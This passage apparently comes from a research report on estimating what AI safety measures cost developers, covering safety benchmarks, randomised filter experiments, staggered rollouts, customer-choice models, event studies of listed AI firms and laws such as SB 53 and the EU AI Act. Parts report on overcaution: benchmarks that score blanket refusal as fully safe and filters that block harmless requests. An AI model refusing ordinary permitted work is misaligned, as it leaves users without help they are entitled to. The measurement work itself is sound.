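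Later studies suggest that the link between safety scores and capability varies from test to test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines whether models choose to use harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and models' general quality as rated by users. Wang and colleagues found that the method of scoring also matters. In R-Judge, one of their tests, a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 if the score counted both unsafe and harmless records, and 0.16 if it counted only harmless ones. The correlation for harmless records alone had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, the same as the number of companies in the safety index. By R-Judge's official score, a model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

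Some tests also can't distinguish between the leading developers. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both got the highest possible score. The test counts a refusal as fully safe, so a model that refused everything would get the same score. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk and found that no model came first on more than two, so a single overall score would hide most of the differences.

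Researchers can avoid these problems by studying one safety measure at a time. To estimate what a filter costs, they only need to know which customers had it and when, so they don't have to rate the developer's safety.

| Design | Cost it estimates | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in a filter's strictness | One developer acting alone | Each customer's filter setting, use and spending |
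| Staggered introduction | One developer acting alone | Dates of introduction, and sales by product or region |
| Customer-choice model | Acting alone and acting together | Prices, use and features of competing models |
| Event study | Investors' forecast of either cost | Share prices and exact times of announcements |
| New law | All covered developers acting together | Sales and spending before and after, in places with and without the law |

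### Randomly varying a filter

A developer can give randomly chosen customers a stricter filter and compare how many of them stay subscribed with how many other customers do. Suppose it has 100,000 subscribers. Half keep the usual filter, which blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and half get one that blocks 0.15%. Six months later, 90.0% of the first group and 89.4% of the second are still subscribing. The stricter filter reduced retention by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, and with groups this large the true figure is probably between 0.2 and 1.0 points.

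Each person gets a filter at random, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. Because both groups can also choose from the same rival products, the difference between them is the cost of acting alone.

The experiment has to be large. To have 80% power to detect a fall in retention from 90% to 89%, the developer would need about 15,000 customers in each group. To detect a fall to 89.9%, it would need about 1.4 million in each. A popular chatbot has that many users, but a developer with a few thousand business customers could detect only large effects. That developer would also have to assign whole companies to one filter or the other, because colleagues talk to each other and share accounts.

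Kireyev points out that testing a looser policy is ethically difficult because the developer would be deliberately answering risky requests it would normally refuse. The developer can avoid this by testing only stricter settings, as in the example, or by loosening the filter only for requests that a second, more careful check has found harmless.

The main weakness of this design is that it misses the effect of reputation. A bank that buys a model because its developer is known for caution will buy it whichever filter it gets. The experiment would measure the annoyance the filter causes but not the trust it might create, so it could overstate the net cost.

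Developers could also learn a lot from their existing records. Kireyev's method compares similar requests that a model happened to refuse or answer, and labelling the refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. A developer could extend the method by checking which users later cancelled, information that public collections of conversations don't include. But the method only works if the model sometimes answers requests similar to those it refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate, so the strictest models can be the hardest to study.

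If a filter always blocks requests above a certain risk score, a developer could instead compare users whose requests scored just above the threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. Flammer similarly compared shareholder proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed.

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Some safeguards are hard to vary from customer to customer, but a developer can introduce them in one product or region at a time. The estimate is then a difference between two changes:

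Effect = change where the safeguard was introduced − change where it had not yet been introduced

Suppose a developer starts requiring proof of identity in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Between March and June, its revenue grows by 8% in Canada and 10% in Australia. If revenue would otherwise have grown equally fast in both countries, the requirement lowered growth by two percentage points.

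The main threat to a comparison between regions with and without a safety measure is that they might have grown at different rates anyway. A developer may start where misuse is worst or where it has the fewest customers to lose, and those regions may differ in other ways. Choosing the order at random solves this problem if there are enough regions. If three of six regions go first, there are 20 possible choices, so even the most extreme result would have a 10% probability of arising by chance in one direction or the other. If four of eight go first, there are 70 choices and the probability falls to 3%.

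After June, the comparison group should include only places that don't have the safeguard yet. If Canada is still losing two points of growth a quarter because customers there are slow to leave, and Australia loses two points in its first quarter, comparing the two countries will show no effect in Australia.

A developer could use the same design to measure how many customers would wait for a delayed model. It could release a new model two weeks later in some randomly chosen countries and count the cancellations there. But customers who can see that the model is on sale elsewhere may be more patient than customers who don't know when it will arrive, so the experiment might understate the cost of an open-ended delay. It also couldn't measure what happens when a developer delays training and its later models are worse as a result.

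### Correcting for rivals' gains

Outside researchers can't run experiments on a developer's customers, so they might compare the developer with a rival that didn't adopt the safeguard. This would exaggerate the developer's loss, because some of the customers who leave it join the rival.

Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion adopts a filter and loses $200 million, or 2%. Of that, $120 million goes to a rival with revenue of $6 billion, which gains 2%. The difference between their revenue changes is four percentage points, although the filter cost the developer only 2% of its revenue. That difference correctly measures how far the developer has fallen relative to its rival, but the rival's results no longer show what would have happened to the developer without the filter.

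Researchers can correct for this if they know the diversion ratio, d, which is the share of the lost revenue that went to the comparison company:

Developer's loss = measured gap ÷ [1 + d × (developer's revenue ÷ rival's revenue)]

In the example, d is 0.6, so the loss is 4 ÷ [1 + 0.6 × (10 ÷ 6)], or 2%. If researchers wrongly assumed that d was 0.3, they would get 2.7%, and if they assumed 0.9, they would get 1.6%. They could estimate d by asking departing customers where they went, or by using data from a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

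Researchers could also avoid the problem by choosing a comparison group that can't gain from the developer's losses. The developer's own customers in regions without the filter are a good choice. So is a company that sells a different AI product, such as image generation, but whose sales depend on the same general growth in demand for AI. But the less similar the company is to the developer, the less reliably its growth shows how the developer would have grown without the filter.

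### Estimating what customers would pay

Economists often study competing products by assuming that each customer chooses the one with the highest utility, a number that sums up how attractive it is. For an AI model, this could be:

Utility = (a × capability) + (b × safety) − (c × price) + everything else

The weights a, b and c show how much customers care about each feature. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of customers who choose a model is e raised to the power of its utility, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the models on sale. Researchers find the weights that best fit customers' actual choices. Dividing b by c gives how much more customers would pay for one more point of safety. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.5 per dollar, they would pay 40 cents more per million tokens. If b is negative, they would pay to avoid the safety measure.

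Once researchers know the weights, they can estimate a developer's market share under all four combinations of what it and its rival might do. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, one at $3 per million tokens and the other at $2.50, and a safeguard adds two points of safety. The table shows the more expensive developer's market share in each case.

| Who adopts the safeguard | Customers value it (b = 0.2) | Customers dislike it (b = −0.2) |
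|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 44% |
| The more expensive developer only | 54% | 34% |
| The cheaper developer only | 34% | 54% |
| Both | 44% | 44% |

If only the more expensive developer adopted the safeguard, it would gain about 10 points of market share in one case and lose about 10 in the other. If both developers adopted it, their shares would stay the same in either case.

The accuracy of these results depends on the estimated weights, and the weight on price is particularly hard to estimate. Developers charge more for better models, and test scores don't capture everything that makes a model better. Customers may therefore seem less sensitive to price than they are, because they are paying for quality the researchers haven't measured. If this halved the estimate of c to 0.25, the apparent willingness to pay would double to 80 cents. Fradkin notes that researchers would need to observe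 price changes for the same model, and that customers may react differently to brief and lasting changes.

The simple version also assumes that customers who leave one model switch to the others in proportion to each one's popularity. Fradkin's evidence that Claude users mostly switched to another Claude model contradicts this, so researchers would need a version that treats models from the same developer as closer substitutes. They would also have to decide whether "safety" in the formula means actual safety or customers' beliefs about it, since only beliefs can affect a purchase.

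A developer could more directly measure willingness to pay by randomising a price. It could, for example, offer business customers randomly chosen discounts of between 1% and 10% for letting it keep their data for 30 days. If 20% of customers accept at 2% and 60% accept at 5%, the typical customer values not having its data kept at between 2% and 5% of the price. Researchers without access to a developer's customers could ask buyers to choose between hypothetical models with randomly varied features, but people may overstate how much they value safety when they aren't spending real money.

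### Event studies of listed developers

Until recently, outsiders could use event studies only for developers that were part of large listed companies, such as Google and Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's share price is especially useful because almost all of its business is AI. If AI made up a tenth of a larger company's value, a safety measure that cut the value of its AI business by 5% would lower the share price by only 0.5%.

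Researchers will need to wait before they can use Anthropic's shares properly. They usually estimate a share's normal behaviour from months of data, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the company announced its training delay on November 30. Such early movements are a poor guide to how the shares normally follow the market. On their first day, the shares closed 17% above the offer price even though American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

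Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his proposals for new laws, so even minute-by-minute prices can't separate investors' reactions to the two. A developer that wanted to know how investors saw a safety measure could announce it separately from other news.

Researchers would also need many such announcements. If the shares typically move by 5% a day for unrelated reasons, a single announcement must move them by about 10% to stand out from chance. With 25 announcements, an average move of about 2% would be enough.

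News about one developer can also change the share prices of others, which distorts the benchmark. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026), by economists at the consulting firm Brattle, gives two examples. When Intel announced a delay to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell and those of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's rise would have pushed up an index that included it, making Intel's loss look larger than it was. When regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, also rose. An index that included Eli Lilly would make Biogen's gain look smaller than it was.

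Suppose Anthropic announces a delay and its shares fall by 5%. Its rivals gain, lifting an index of AI companies by 1%, and Anthropic's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the index. In an event study, the expected change would be a 1.5% rise, so the estimated loss would be 6.5%. Johannesson and colleagues suggest removing affected rivals from the index, comparing the company only with the market as a whole, or studying price movements within the day. If several methods give similar results, the estimate is more believable.

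Rivals' share prices are also evidence in themselves. They should rise if investors expect one developer's delay to send customers to its rivals, but all developers' shares may fall together if investors expect a law that would slow everyone.

A share price reflects both expected profit and the risk of disaster, so it may not move if a safeguard reduces both. Option prices can help separate the two effects. Ceccarelli and Wang studied options that pay out if a company's shares fall very far, and found that after ChatGPT's release this protection became relatively more expensive for companies with poor records on social risks. If a developer announced a new safeguard and its share price stayed the same while this protection became cheaper, investors would probably expect lower profits in a normal year and a smaller chance of disaster.

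### Learning from laws

A law that applies to all the leading developers shows what a safety measure costs when they adopt it together. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and further duties on those that sell the most powerful models.

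Published estimates of compliance costs are a poor guide to what leading developers pay. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value. Outside verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. These were forecasts for products such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission had a reason to present its own proposal as affordable.

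The cost of a law also includes only what the law changes. Suppose a developer spent $15 million a year on tests and reports before a law and $20 million a year afterwards. The law cost it $5 million a year, even though an accountant might record $20 million as compliance. The developer may have done some of the earlier spending because it expected the law. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A study that started when a law took effect would therefore miss part of the cost.

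Researchers could estimate the Act's effect on sales by comparing the same developers' revenue growth inside and outside the EU. If their combined revenue grew by 40% in the EU and 46% in similar countries, the Act might have lowered growth by six percentage points. But the gap could also come from other European laws that affect AI, such as privacy laws, or from a weaker European economy. Developers may also find it simpler to follow European rules everywhere. Growth would then slow equally in both places, and the comparison would show no cost even if the cost was large.

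Researchers could in principle compare companies just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but there are too few companies for this to work. A law can also fail to cover some competitors. If a European bank could switch from a developer that follows the rules to an open model from one that doesn't, the covered developers would still face some of the cost of acting alone.

### What developers would have to disclose

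Most of these designs depend on information that only developers have. The most useful disclosures would be:

- the dates and scope of every important change to a safeguard, and which customers it affected;
- how many requests each safeguard blocked or passed to a weaker model, and how many of these were harmless in a checked sample;
- use, spending and cancellations by product, region and type of customer, as percentages if not in dollars;
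- planned and actual release dates, with the reasons for each delay;
- computing power and staff devoted to safety, with work that also improves the product listed separately;
- the reasons customers gave for leaving or for choosing the developer;
- the results of all experiments on safeguards, including those that found no effect.

Developers have some good reasons to keep this information private. Details of exactly which requests a filter blocks and when its settings changed would help someone get around it. Cancellation figures would help rivals target unhappy customers, and competition law may limit what rivals can share with each other. Detailed records could also reveal what individual customers were doing.

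Other reasons concern how people might use the results. A developer that found its safeguards were expensive might face pressure from shareholders to weaken them. If it found they cost almost nothing, it would have a harder time arguing against regulation or presenting its caution as a sacrifice. After an accident, lawyers could use an experiment to argue that the company had known about a safer setting and rejected it to protect sales.

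The Future of Life Institute's safety index shows how limited voluntary disclosure can be. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey in 2026, and xAI was not among them for the first time. Companies also rarely publish what they spend to protect their models from theft, so the institute couldn't grade them on it.

An independent research group could analyse a developer's data inside the company and publish only the result. For example, it could report that blocking another 0.1% of harmless requests lowered retention by 0.6 percentage points, without revealing the filter's settings or any customer's name. The developer would have to agree to publication before seeing the result, since otherwise it could release only the findings that suited it. If several developers separately gave the same group their data, the group could estimate how many customers moved between them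 without any developer seeing another's figures.
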